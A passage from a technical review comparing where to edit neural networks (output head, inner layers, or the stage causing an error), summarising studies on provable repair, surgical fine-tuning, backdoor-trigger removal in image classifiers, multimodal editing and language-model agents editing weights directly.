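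Requiring the right class to score higher than every other class now gives a set of linear inequalities in Δ. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies them is a linear program, which existing solvers can solve quickly and exactly. The editor can measure the size of Δ by the sum of the absolute weight changes or by the largest single change.

One of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples has one input number, three hidden units and one output. The network returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The first output should lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. A change to the first layer gives

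N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

Δ₂ and Δ₃ change the weights into the second and third hidden units, and Δ₄ changes the constant added to the third. To meet the first requirement, Δ₂ must be at least 0.6. Setting it to 0.6 lowers the second output to −1.9, so the remaining changes must raise that output by 1.7. The smallest change that does this is Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13. The absolute changes add up to about 1.73, and no smaller total at this layer corrects both outputs.

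Sometimes the solver reports that no solution exists. This proves only that no change to the value weights of this one layer satisfies all the requirements together. Changing another layer, or several layers, might still work. For an inner layer, even an ordinary edit of the same weights might work, because it could switch units that the decoupled network holds fixed. The result carries over directly to the ordinary network only at a linear head, where no later units could switch. At the head, the editor can always repair a single image with non-zero features by raising the weights of the right class along those features until that class scores highest. A head repair can be impossible only when at least two inputs have conflicting requirements.

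After an inner-layer repair with this method, the user must keep and run both sets of weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave converting the result back to an ordinary network for future work.

### SqueezeNet, foggy digits and aircraft advice

Sotoudeh and Thakur's main comparison of layers used SqueezeNet, a small convolutional image classifier, cut down to nine classes. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary validation images but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection that such networks commonly misclassify. They repaired each of ten layers separately, using 100, 200, 400 or all 752 of these photographs at once. They also fine-tuned the whole network, with two batch sizes, until it classified every photograph in the set correctly. The table gives drawdown in percentage points on about 500 ordinary images.

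| Photographs corrected together | Best single layer | Worst single layer | Fine-tuning all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 8.2 and 10.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 11.1 and 13.8 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 13.4 and 15.4 |

Repairs to later layers consistently had low drawdown (loss of accuracy on other inputs), while repairs to earlier layers could be far more damaging, so Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest trying later layers first. With up to 400 photographs to correct, every layer had a repair. With all 752, seven layers had one, the solver proved that two had none, and it ran out of time on the remaining one.

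This is good evidence for late edits, because the usual explanations, a poor optimizer and unexpected switching, can't account for the damage from early ones. Every layer received its smallest possible repair, and no unit could switch. Early edits probably do more damage because a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. A weight in an early convolutional layer acts at every position of every image and feeds all the classes.

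The figures for the best layer probably make it look slightly better than it is, since Sotoudeh and Thakur picked it by its drawdown on the same images. One percentage point is only about five images, so the dip to 1.1 at 200 photographs may be chance. Both problems are far too small to explain a gap of 35 points or more between the best and worst layers. A more serious weakness is that Sotoudeh and Thakur did not measure generalization here, because the photographs have no common feature that a repair should carry over to other images.

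In the experiment on handwritten digits, the last layer was not the safest to edit. The network had three fully connected layers and correctly classified 96.5% of clean digits but only about 20% of digits overlaid with fog. Each requirement covered a line of images from a clean digit to its foggy version, and the network had to classify the digit correctly at every density of fog along that line. The output is linear within any stretch of the line where no unit switches, so checking the end points of each stretch is enough. For 100 lines, this meant checking 16,024 points. The table shows drawdown on clean digits and the gain in accuracy on 10,000 foggy test images, both in percentage points.

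| Lines corrected together | Layer 2: drawdown | Layer 2: gain on fog | Layer 3 (last): drawdown | Layer 3 (last): gain on fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 30.7 | 5.7 | 32.1 |
| 25 | 1.8 | 35.5 | 5.5 | 38.3 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 38.3 | 5.9 | 44.5 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 5.9 | 46.0 |

Repairing layer 2 always reduced accuracy on clean digits by less than half as much as repairing layer 3, the last layer, but repairing layer 3 generalized slightly better. One would expect this trade-off if the last layer's features overlap more between inputs, because a correction there would reach more foggy digits and disturb more clean ones. Repairing 100 lines took 18 seconds in layer 3 and almost 11 minutes in layer 2. Sotoudeh and Thakur didn't test the first layer, which has too many weights for the solver to handle comfortably, so their results don't show that editing earlier layers is safer in general.

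Fine-tuning the whole network also did better here than on SqueezeNet, but only at the lower of two learning rates. At that rate, with at least 25 lines, it beat the last-layer repair on both measures. With 100 lines, its drawdown was 3.2 points and its gain on fog was 60.0 points. At the higher rate, drawdown was between 31 and 56 points, and one run never recovered. Fine-tuning gives no guarantee for the points between the sampled images.

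A third test used a seven-layer network from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, which advises aircraft how to turn. The network broke a safety rule in parts of its input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur took ten flat slices of that space containing violations and required correct advice at every point on them. With the rest of the decoupled network fixed, only editing the last layer could meet this requirement. That edit also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other violations and spoiled none of 5,466 inputs that had been right.

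All of these repairs correct many inputs together. Correcting a single image imposes far fewer constraints, so the smallest change needed is likely to be smaller at every layer. The ranking of the layers may or may not stay the same.

### Last layer or the layer before it

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) more directly compares editing the last layer with editing the fully connected layer just before it. Both versions of its repair tool look for a few suspicious weights and use a constraint solver to find small changes to them, but they give the solver different targets.

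When editing the last layer, the solver must make the right class score higher than the others. Using the same target for the layer before it would require constraints that cover the rest of the network, and Usman and colleagues warn that these can become unmanageably numerous. They therefore give the solver a target inside the layer. They record which of the layer's units are on or off for many training images, then use a decision tree to find patterns that correctly classified images of one class share, such as "unit 2 off, unit 3 on". For a misclassified image, they suspect the units that differ from the most common pattern for its correct class. The solver changes weights until these units match. An image that matches the pattern will probably be classified correctly, but this is not guaranteed.

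Usman and colleagues illustrate the difference between inner-layer and last-layer repair with a network of two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each and two classes. The input (1.5, 2) is misclassified as class 1. Its activation pattern in the second hidden layer is (on, on), while correctly classified inputs of class 0 have (off, on). Changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 turns the first unit off and corrects the class. The input (0.6, 1) is misclassified as class 0, but its pattern already matches that of a correctly classified input of class 1, so the inner-layer repair has no different pattern to produce. Raising one last-layer weight from 1.5 to 1.6 corrects the class.

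In the same network, an edit before the last layer can also correct (0.6, 1). Raising a weight into the second hidden layer from 2 to 2.06 leaves every unit's on-off state unchanged and moves the scores from 5.91 and 5.62 to about 5.78 and 5.84. Class 1 now has the higher score, and the other five inputs in the example keep their correct classes. The obstacle to correcting the input at this layer was the pattern used as a target, which ignores how strongly a unit is on. Any advantage for the last layer in NNrepair may therefore come partly from its better target.

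The experiments used classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Usman and colleagues tried to repair ordinary errors and two kinds of deliberately caused errors. "Poisoned" networks had learned during training to give a fixed wrong class whenever a white square appeared in the corner, and "adversarial" images contain tiny changes designed to mislead the network. The table shows changes in test accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns show the side effect on normal images of repairs made for a different purpose.

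| Errors to repair | Inner layer: gain | Last layer: gain | Inner layer: change on normal images | Last layer: change on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weaker MNIST model | 0.20 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Ordinary, stronger MNIST model | 0.02 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Poisoned, MNIST | 1.81 | 45.56 | −0.01 | −3.11 |
| Poisoned, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 3.77 | +0.02 | −0.61 |
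| Adversarial, MNIST | 3.87 | 10.40 | −4.15 | −3.14 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.07 | −0.27 |

Usman and colleagues conclude that neither layer is consistently better to repair. Repairing the last layer worked much better on three of the four sets of deliberately damaged inputs, but it usually reduced accuracy on normal images more. NNrepair solves for each class separately and then combines the ten solutions, and the one very large gain, 45.56 points on poisoned digits, depended on how they were combined. The best method produced that gain, while a vote among the ten repaired versions produced none.

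The two repairs also differed in how many images the solver received and how many weights it could change. At the last layer, it received five misclassified and five correctly classified images per class, with more correct ones added in some runs, and could change five weights for each class. At the inner layer, it received all failing images that shared a typical error pattern and over 100 correctly classified ones, and could change a tenth of the weights into each suspicious unit. The comparison helps judge the two practical procedures, but it can't isolate the effect of the layer. Again, no repair targeted a single image.

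### Rewriting a concept for all classes

Editing the head changes the scores of particular classes, but some errors affect many classes in the same way. A classifier trained on few images of snow may misclassify cars, vans and buses on snowy roads. Raising the score of "police van" for one snowy photograph doesn't correct the errors on buses, and may cause the classifier to label a bus as a police van.

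Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, edit a concept instead. They use the rank-one update from David Bau's work on image generation, which ROME also builds on. Their procedure uses no class labels. The editor takes one photograph of a police van and makes a second version in which snow covers the road. The key is the chosen layer's input for the snowy region, and the value is its output for the same region in the original photograph. After the edit, the layer returns road features for snow, so the unchanged layers above it treat the snow as road.

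In VGG16, a convolutional classifier, editing with this single pair of images reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning one layer, or that layer and all those above it, with the same pair did not. Among 246 standard test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three more errors. A second test used CLIP, a model that matches images with text and mistakes household objects for iPods when they have a note labeled "iPod" stuck on them. Editing CLIP with one example, so that it treated the note as a blank patch, corrected all of these errors in the test.

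A larger test used automatically altered images, such as vehicles with wooden wheels. Each edit used three example pairs from one class. Rewriting often removed more than 20% of the errors that the alteration had caused in other classes. Both forms of fine-tuning corrected the class they had trained on but usually caused more errors in other classes than they removed. Fine-tuning on more examples often made this worse.

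Rewriting and the narrower form of fine-tuning each change one layer, so the number of layers can't account for the difference between them. Fine-tuning trains the network to output a class label, which is easiest to achieve by favouring that class whenever snow or wooden wheels appear. Editing one class's weights in the head has the same weakness. Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer for each method by its results on validation images, rejecting settings that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25%. Their main results therefore support editing features before the head when an error affects several classes, but the best depth for the edit has to be found by trial.

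### One new neuron per mistake

Transformer-Patcher, which Huang, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2023, stays near the output but avoids altering any existing weight. For each mistake it adds a neuron to the last feed-forward layer. In the key-value notation of Geva and colleagues, the layer becomes

FF′(x) = FF(x) + f(x·k + b)v

where k, b and v are new. Training adjusts these numbers so that the neuron is active for the mistaken input and v pushes the prediction towards the right answer. It also penalizes activity on a stored sample of other inputs. The method works through mistakes one at a time and keeps the earlier neurons, so the total can reach thousands even though each step corrects a single error.

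Unlike an ordinary head edit, the new neuron has a threshold b, which limits how far the correction spreads to inputs with overlapping features. The neuron adds nothing, or almost nothing with smoother activation functions, unless x·k exceeds −b. Suppose x·k is 5 for the mistaken input and 3 for an unrelated one. A linear edit along k would apply three fifths of the correction to the unrelated input, while the neuron with b = −4 would apply none.

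The effect of the value v is easy to train near the end of the network because v has only a short path to the output. But the formula doesn't require the neuron to be in the last layer, and a similar neuron in an earlier layer could use the same threshold. Good locality from such a patch is therefore at least as much evidence for the threshold as for the layer.

### What language models choose to edit

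The most recent evidence for editing the head comes from editors that could change any layer. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (November 2026) had language models repair image classifiers by changing their weights directly. The two main editors were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each request specified eight misclassified images from one group, or five images of a concept that should move to another class, along with 64 images whose predictions should stay the same. The editor could see the network's internal numbers and predictions, but not the images.

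Opus changed the head's weights in 296 of 308 attempts and the backbone (everything below the head) in 14. Astra changed the head's weights in 291 of 292 attempts and the backbone in 4. The backbone edits were also close to the output. All but one adjusted the constants just before the last activation function of a ResNet-18, a convolutional network.

A typical edit by Opus is simple. It compares the average features of the images to be corrected with those of the reference images and picks the features that differ most. Ropinski and Kranz approximate the result as

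W′ = W + β(eₜ − e_y)dᵀ

Here d marks the distinctive features, eₜ and e_y select the head's rows for the right class t and the wrong class y, and β is the strength of the edit. For an image with features f(x), the edit raises the right class's score by β d·f(x) and lowers the wrong class's score by the same amount. Suppose the wrong class leads by 3 points on average and the average of d·f(x) is 2. For the right class to lead by 1 point on average after the edit, β must be (3 + 1)/(2·2) = 1. The edit doesn't change the scores of an image with none of the distinctive features.

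Such edits work reasonably well but have side effects. On classifiers with standard training, Opus's edits for the error-correction requests fixed 45% to 88% of further errors of the same kind, depending on the dataset and network. They also caused errors on 0.4% to 7% of the images outside the group that the classifiers had previously classified correctly. The success figures count held-out images, so they measure generalization from eight examples.

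The editors' preference for the head does not establish that it is the best place to edit. Ropinski and Kranz did not have the same editor solve the same requests once in the head and once in the backbone, which would settle the question. Their rules also make the head convenient, and a sensible engineer with the same tools would probably start there too. The editors had no gradients, which are the usual way to learn how an inner weight affects the output. They did have a tool that lists how much each final feature contributes to the difference between two class scores, which is almost enough to specify a head edit. They could read only 512 weights at a time, in at most 30 reads, while a single edit could rewrite the whole head.

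Opus seems to have edited the backbone partly in response to difficulty. Twelve of its 14 backbone edits were on a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background can mislead the classifier. With standard training, Opus edited the backbone of this network in 5 of 8 attempts. This was also among the hardest settings, with a net score (success minus side effects) of 0.41, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 on the four easiest. So Opus did turn to the backbone when head edits worked poorly, though the results do not show whether this helped. In a separate experiment, Ropinski and Kranz trained a network to suit backbone edits as well. Opus then used them in 3 of 8 attempts instead of 1, and its net score was 0.61 instead of 0.73, a difference that could easily be chance with so few attempts.

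The count of 14 in 308 is therefore mainly evidence of what is convenient for an editor with these tools, though it does establish that head edits are often good enough.

### When two inputs have the same final features

In the two-layer example, the inputs e and r reached the head as the same vector, so no edit to the head could correct the output for one without changing the output for the other. Transformer-Patcher has the same limit if two inputs reach the layer it edits as identical vectors, because the neuron it adds responds identically to both.

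Exact coincidence is rare in a large network, but a near miss is almost as bad. Suppose an edit should raise one class's score by d for the image x and by nothing for x′. Then the change Δv must satisfy Δv·f(x) = d and Δv·f(x′) = 0. Subtracting gives

Δv·(f(x) − f(x′)) = d

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the length of Δv is at least d/|f(x) − f(x′)|. To raise a score by 2 when the two feature vectors are 4 apart, a length of 0.5 may be enough. If they are only 0.1 apart, the edit needs a length of at least 20, and a change that large can move the scores of many other images. The advantage of an easy bound then turns against the head, because the bound |Δv||h| is forty times higher.

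None of these experiments selected inputs with matching final features, but the Waterbirds results fit the argument. On Waterbirds, Opus's changes to the head were about five times as large on standard networks as on networks that Ropinski and Kranz had trained to be easy to edit. Their training method makes small practice edits to the head and adjusts all the layers so that these edits succeed. Averaged over all nine settings, it raised Opus's net score from 0.60 to 0.72 and Astra's from 0.63 to 0.74. The kind of edit hardly changed, but the training changed the features so that a small change to the head could achieve more.

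An earlier layer can do better only if it still receives different vectors from the two inputs. It always receives at least as much information about the input as the layers above it, because a layer cannot restore a distinction that an earlier one has erased. In networks with skip connections, this applies to everything that reaches the later layer, including what bypasses the layers in between. The effect of the edit must also survive the fixed layers above, which may be the ones that merge the two inputs. If they map both inputs to the same features because they do not respond to whatever distinguishes them, an earlier edit has to translate the difference into something they do respond to. This can fail. In the collision-avoidance network, the earlier layers received all the information about the aircraft's situation, but no repair existed in any of them.

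## The case for editing the stage that causes the error

Late and early edits can both fail, so supporters of a third view choose which layer to edit based on what caused the error, and leave the parts that already work unchanged. If a network misclassifies a photograph because it is blurred, they edit a layer near the input so that later layers again receive features they handle well. If the network extracts the right features but assigns the wrong label, they edit the head.

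### Three kinds of shift

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) provided the main evidence for this view in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They adapted classifiers trained on one collection of images to another, usually with a few hundred to a few thousand new images. Each time, they trained one block of layers and froze the rest, then compared the result with training every layer.

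Lee and colleagues sorted the changes between collections into three kinds. In an input-level shift, the pictures show the same things but with blur, noise or frost. In a feature-level shift, the classes stay the same but their members differ, so that "vegetables" covers different vegetables. In an output-level shift, the link between features and labels changes. For CIFAR-Flip, they replaced each label y, a number from 0 to 9, with 9 − y. In the original Waterbirds and CelebA images, a misleading attribute is correlated with the label, such as the water background behind most waterbirds. The new collection removes that correlation. The table gives accuracy on the new collection in percent.

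| Dataset | Kind of shift | Best part to train | No training | Best part only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | input | first block | 52.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet-C | input | first block | 18.2 | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Living-17 | feature | middle block | 80.7 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Entity-30 | feature | middle block | 58.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-Flip | output | last layer | 0 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
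| Waterbirds | output | last layer | 31.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | output | last layer | 27.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

In all seven cases, the best block to train corresponds to the kind of shift. The advantage over training all layers is often small, and on Living-17 it is within the margin of error. The largest advantage, 7.9 points, is on CIFAR-Flip, where the researchers changed only the labels.

Choosing the wrong part can do far more harm. Lee and colleagues measured this by adding noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 classifier, then retraining each part separately.

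| Part retrained | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining the damaged part restored accuracy to about 92% every time, and retraining most other parts did much worse. The exception was damage to the last layer, which retraining the third block repaired equally well, so knowing the cause of an error does not always single out one layer to edit. Retraining the last layer after damage to the third block reached only 62.0% accuracy. The third block can probably learn to produce features that suit a damaged last layer, while the last layer can't recover distinctions that a damaged block has lost.

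### Why the wrong layer can fail completely

Lee and colleagues also prove that the wrong layer may be unable to correct an error at all. Their network has two layers and computes

f(x) = v·ReLU(Bx)

Suppose a two-layer ReLU network without biases, whose first layer has weights B, gives the right answer for every original input x. Each input is now distorted to Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, but the right answers stay the same. Changing the first layer's weights to BA⁻¹ corrects every prediction, because BA⁻¹(Ax) = Bx. Changing the head instead may not help. If A reverses the sign of every input number, hidden units that were all on for x are all off for Ax. The head then receives only zeros, so it gives a score of zero whatever its weights are.

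Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every right answer is multiplied by t. Replacing the head's weights v with tv corrects every prediction, but changing the first layer's weights B may not help. For example, if t = −1 and all the head's weights are positive, the right answers become negative, but hidden units that are never negative can't produce a negative output, whatever B is.

Another theorem compares training only the first layer with training both, using an even simpler network, f(x) = v(b·x), with one hidden unit and no ReLU. The new collection mixes familiar inputs with inputs that point in directions absent from the original training. It has enough examples to cover the new directions but too few to cover all the familiar ones. Training b alone learns the new directions and leaves the uncovered familiar ones unchanged. Training both layers also changes v, which multiplies every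 score. If v grows by 10%, the score of each familiar input that the examples do not cover also grows by 10%, even though it was already right.

The proofs show what can happen in networks built for the purpose, but not how often the cause of a real misclassification is confined to one stage.

### Adapting to one image

Surgical fine-tuning adapts a network to a new collection of images, so it provides only indirect evidence about how to correct a single prediction. Lee and colleagues measure accuracy on other images from that collection, which is similar to measuring generalization, but they do not measure locality. On CIFAR-Flip, which changes the label of every image, a perfectly adapted network would get every image wrong by the original labels.

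Some of their experiments come closer to a single edit. On CIFAR-10-C, training the early layers still helped with one image per class, ten in total. They also tried MEMO, a method that adapts a network to one image without using its label. MEMO makes altered copies of the image and adjusts the weights so that the average prediction over the copies becomes more confident. They either restored the original weights after each image or carried the changes over to the next. The table gives accuracy in percent.

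| Layers changed | CIFAR-10-C, weights restored | CIFAR-10-C, changes kept | ImageNet-C, weights restored | ImageNet-C, changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | – | 46.5 | – |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| All layers | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |

When the weights were restored after each image, changing all layers worked best on both datasets. When the changes accumulated, changing all layers destroyed the ImageNet classifier, while changing only the first layer did it little harm and helped a good deal on CIFAR-10-C. Restricting the change therefore mainly protects other predictions and hardly helps correct the current one. On CIFAR-10-C, changing the first layer still worked better than changing the last in both settings, as the theory of matching stages predicts for distorted images. But MEMO makes these changes without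 the right answer, so they are not edits towards a chosen output.

### Scoring layers with a clean and a corrupted input

Surgical fine-tuning leaves the user to decide what kind of shift has occurred. In March 2026, Peiyu Yang and colleagues published attribution-guided rectification, a method that instead calculates a score for each layer. It starts from a corrupted input x̃ and a clean input x. For example, x̃ might be a photograph of a lizard with a small logo, which a poisoned classifier labels as a fish, and x the same photograph without the logo, which the classifier labels correctly. As in the snow edit by Santurkar and colleagues, the editor applies a rank-one update with the key k\* from x̃ and the value from x.

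To choose the layer, consider the gap between the network's predictions on x and x̃. If the editor applies only a small fraction η of the update at layer l, then

gap after edit = gap before edit − ηG(l) + smaller terms

The first-order decrease coefficient G(l) measures how fast an edit at layer l initially closes the gap, so the layer with the largest G(l) is the most promising.

Yang and colleagues estimate its size with integrated gradients, a method for dividing a change in the output among the features that contributed to it. They blend x̃ gradually into x and record how strongly the prediction depends on each feature of the layer along the way. The attribution of feature i is

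Mᵢ = (feature i for x − feature i for x̃) × (average gradient for feature i)

They then combine the list of attributions M with the direction C⁻¹k\* in which the rank-one update changes the weights:

score(l) = ‖M(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ‖

The norm of the matrix formed by multiplying a column vector by a row vector is the product of the two vectors' lengths. If one layer has attributions (3, 4) and an editing direction of length 0.4, its score is 5 × 0.4 = 2. A layer with attributions (7, 0) and a direction of length 0.2 scores 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, so the editor would choose the first layer.

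The score is only a rough estimate of G(l). It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an edit closes the gap or widens it. Yang and colleagues argue that layers are comparable because the attributions at each layer add up to the same total change in the prediction. For inner layers, their formula guarantees this only if the features change at a constant rate as x̃ turns into x, which they may not do in a deep network.

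Yang and colleagues first edited eight layers of ResNet-18 classifiers one at a time, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, to remove either hidden triggers or misleading patterns. No single layer was best in every case. They then compared the score's ranking of layers with the measured ranking in 12 classifiers of three designs. The score's first choice was the best layer in nine of them. Picking at random from the 8 to 16 candidate layers would be right in about one of the 12, so the score is clearly informative, though 12 is a small sample.

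The next table shows edits that used a single clean image to disable a hidden trigger. "Attack success" is the percentage of images with the trigger that the network still assigns to the attacker's class, so lower is better.

| Edit | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.67 | 99.94 | 69.05 | 87.24 |
| Fine-tuning the last convolutional layer | 90.83 | 73.07 | 65.95 | 79.91 |
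| Rank-one edit of the last layer | 92.93 | 2.57 | 67.87 | 3.01 |
| Rank-one edits where the score is highest | 93.65 | 1.34 | 66.77 | 1.61 |

One pair of images was enough to correct a large class of errors. In a separate test, a pair with the trigger in the bottom right corner also cut attack success for triggers elsewhere in the image, from over 99% to about 9%. But most of the improvement in the table comes from the rank-one update, which works well even at the last layer. Choosing the layer by score reduced attack success by only another one or two points, and it lowered accuracy on ImageNet by about one point. The choice mattered more with a different logo, where it lowered attack success on ImageNet from 15.24% to 6.15%. The scored version also picks a new layer each round and may change several, so this is not a strict comparison of one layer with another.

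The need for a clean version of each input limits the method more than these details do. Yang and colleagues planted the logos themselves, so they had both versions of each image. For photographs of skin lesions, they had to make the clean versions by hand. Some of the benign lesions had coloured patches beside them, and the classifier had learned to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. The researchers covered the patches in ten photographs with skin from elsewhere in the picture. Before they edited the network, its accuracy on benign lesions was 26 points higher with a patch than without one; afterwards, the gap was 1.5 points. Anyone who can prepare such a pair already knows what misled the network. The method can't correct a network that mistakes a volleyball for a basketball because they look alike, or one that gives an outdated answer about the prime minister, because neither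 input has a clean version.

### Vision and language parts

Models that answer questions about images seem ideal for testing this view, because one part processes the picture and another writes the answer. In *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) edited the two parts separately. MEND, an editor that Mitchell and colleagues developed for language models, had a success rate of 99.4% on the language part of BLIP-2 and 65.2% on the vision part. Cheng and colleagues explain the gap with the usual argument for late edits, that they change the output directly.

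In BLIP-2, the "vision" edits changed the Q-Former, which condenses the image encoder's output for the language model. In MiniGPT-4, they changed the layer that connects the encoder to the language model. Neither edit changed the encoder itself. Fine-tuning also reversed the ranking. On BLIP-2, fine-tuning the Q-Former corrected 60.6% of answers exactly, compared with 57.7% for the last language layer. Text-only questions do not pass through the Q-Former, so editing it left all of their answers unchanged, while the language edit left only 21.7% unchanged. Both edits changed over 90% of the answers to unrelated questions about images.

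More basically, Cheng and colleagues did not sort the errors by cause. A model may give the wrong answer about a bird because it mistakes the bird for another species, or because it recognizes the species but lacks the fact. Under the theory, the first error should be corrected with a vision edit and the second with a language edit, so results averaged over both kinds of error can't test the theory. *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* (2024) adds that existing benchmarks focus on textual knowledge, which suits editors designed for language models.

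*MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates errors of misrecognition from errors of misreading and matches each to the visual or textual component of the model's knowledge. But these are components of a fact and need not correspond to particular layers. None of the four editing methods tested in the paper reliably kept the two components consistent.

A high success rate for language edits can also mislead. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that edited models may give the new answer whenever the wording resembles the edited question, whatever the image shows. Such an edit changes the answer to one question but doesn't correct how the model processes the image.

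### One flaw, several heads

An edit can also correct a classifier's outputs but leave the cause in place in an earlier layer. This shows up in a network with several heads on a shared body, because the other heads still receive the faulty features. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026), in *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, studied OmniLearned, a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. At a threshold that accepts 80% of jets in its W boson class, adding a single photon with 0.1% of the jet's momentum reduced the share accepted to 54%.

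The researchers traced the flaw to the training data. OmniLearned was trained on several datasets, and one of them contained weaker photons and neutral hadrons than another. The network learned to treat these weak particles as a sign of which dataset a jet came from. The researchers restored the outputs of individual attention heads to their values for the unmodified jet, much as in causal tracing, and found that three heads accounted for most of the effect.

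They then compared three repairs. The first fine-tuned the attention modules throughout the body. The second removed one direction from the weights of each of the three heads. They found these directions with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split internal vectors into more interpretable components. In the third, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 edited the weights directly, without gradients. All three changed more than one layer and aimed to correct a general behaviour rather than a single prediction.

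The table shows results for the smallest model. "Response to real changes" is the network's reaction to meaningful differences between jets divided by its reaction before the repair, so 1 is ideal. For the last column, the researchers trained a new head to predict the jet's mass and measured how much one weak photon changed that prediction.

| Repair | Changed parameters | Share of flaw left in classifier | Response to real changes | Shift in predicted mass (GeV) |
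|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 63,240 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 5.0 |
| Removing three directions | 1,533 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Agents | 10,122 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.1 |

Fine-tuning and the agents corrected the classifier almost equally well. But after fine-tuning, the new head still showed about half of the original shift, so the shared features must have kept part of the flaw. The agents' edits sometimes left the flaw in place too. After their edits, OmniLearned's jet-generating head still reacted to the weak photon about as strongly as before in two of three runs on the medium model and one of three on the large model. Fine-tuning repaired the generator in all three sizes. Neither method therefore reliably fixes the cause, and a test on the corrected output can't show whether an edit has fixed it.

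The location of the successful edits gives the theory some support. Most of the agents built a small detector for weak neutral particles in an early block and used it to hide them from later layers. None of their edits acted mainly on the attention head with the largest effect. The theory recommends an early change for a misread input, but editing the three heads also removed most of the flaw in the small model. The same approach left 35% of the flaw in the medium model and 58% in the large model, where the effect was spread over more heads in both cases.

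### When nobody knows the cause

The main practical objection to this approach is that a person who sees a wrong output usually doesn't know which stage produced it. In most of their experiments, Lee and colleagues could tell the stage from the dataset's design, but for two datasets with natural shifts they had to judge for themselves. They considered tissue images from different hospitals close to an input-level shift because the lighting differs, and satellite images from different regions close to a feature-level shift because the buildings differ. Training the first layer worked best for the tissue images (95.6%, compared with 92.3% for all layers), and training the last three blocks worked best for the satellite images (44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers). With a different optimizer, the first layer's advantage on the tissue images shrank to half a percentage point, and in a larger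 network, training all layers was slightly better on the satellite images.

Even when an error is well understood, it may not be clear which stage to edit. Lee and colleagues classify Waterbirds, where models rely on the background, as an output-level problem, and they get their best result from the last layer. Yang and colleagues corrected the same reliance with ten clean images. Accuracy on the hardest group of birds rose from 62.9% to 66.8% when they edited the last feature layer, and to 69.2% when they used their score to choose the layers. The methods and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but knowing that a model relies on the background does not seem to be enough to determine which layer to edit.

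Automated diagnosis can fail when the model has trouble recognizing the input. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) describes an editor for multimodal models that looks for the neurons responsible for an answer separately in text and images. When a question mentioned only "the bird in the image" and the model did not recognize the bird well, the image search selected neurons that had little to do with that bird. The text search also failed, picking a neuron that responded to word beginnings such as "War" and "Ward" when the goal was to teach the model that the bird was a kind of warbler.

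When the cause of an error is unknown, gradients can partly guide the choice of which layers to train. Lee and colleagues divided the length of each layer's gradient by the length of its weights and trained layers with a higher ratio faster. In the experiment with added noise, this method gave the damaged block the highest learning rates. On the seven datasets in the first table, it did at least as well as training all layers equally, but usually worse than training the best single block. On CIFAR-Flip, it reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for training the last layer alone.

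Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested more directly how much explaining the cause helps. One group of agents received only a description of the flaw. A second received no description but could look up the wanted output for any jet. A third received the full explanation and the exact rule for computing the wanted outputs. The median error left after the repair was 33%, 12% and 8% of the original, respectively, in the small model, and 32%, 10% and 19% in the large one. With only three runs per group, the difference between the last two groups is uncertain, though the explanation did help agents find a good repair sooner in the small model. Agents that could look up the wanted outputs did much better than those with only the description, even without being told the cause.

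## The case for choosing the layer by trial

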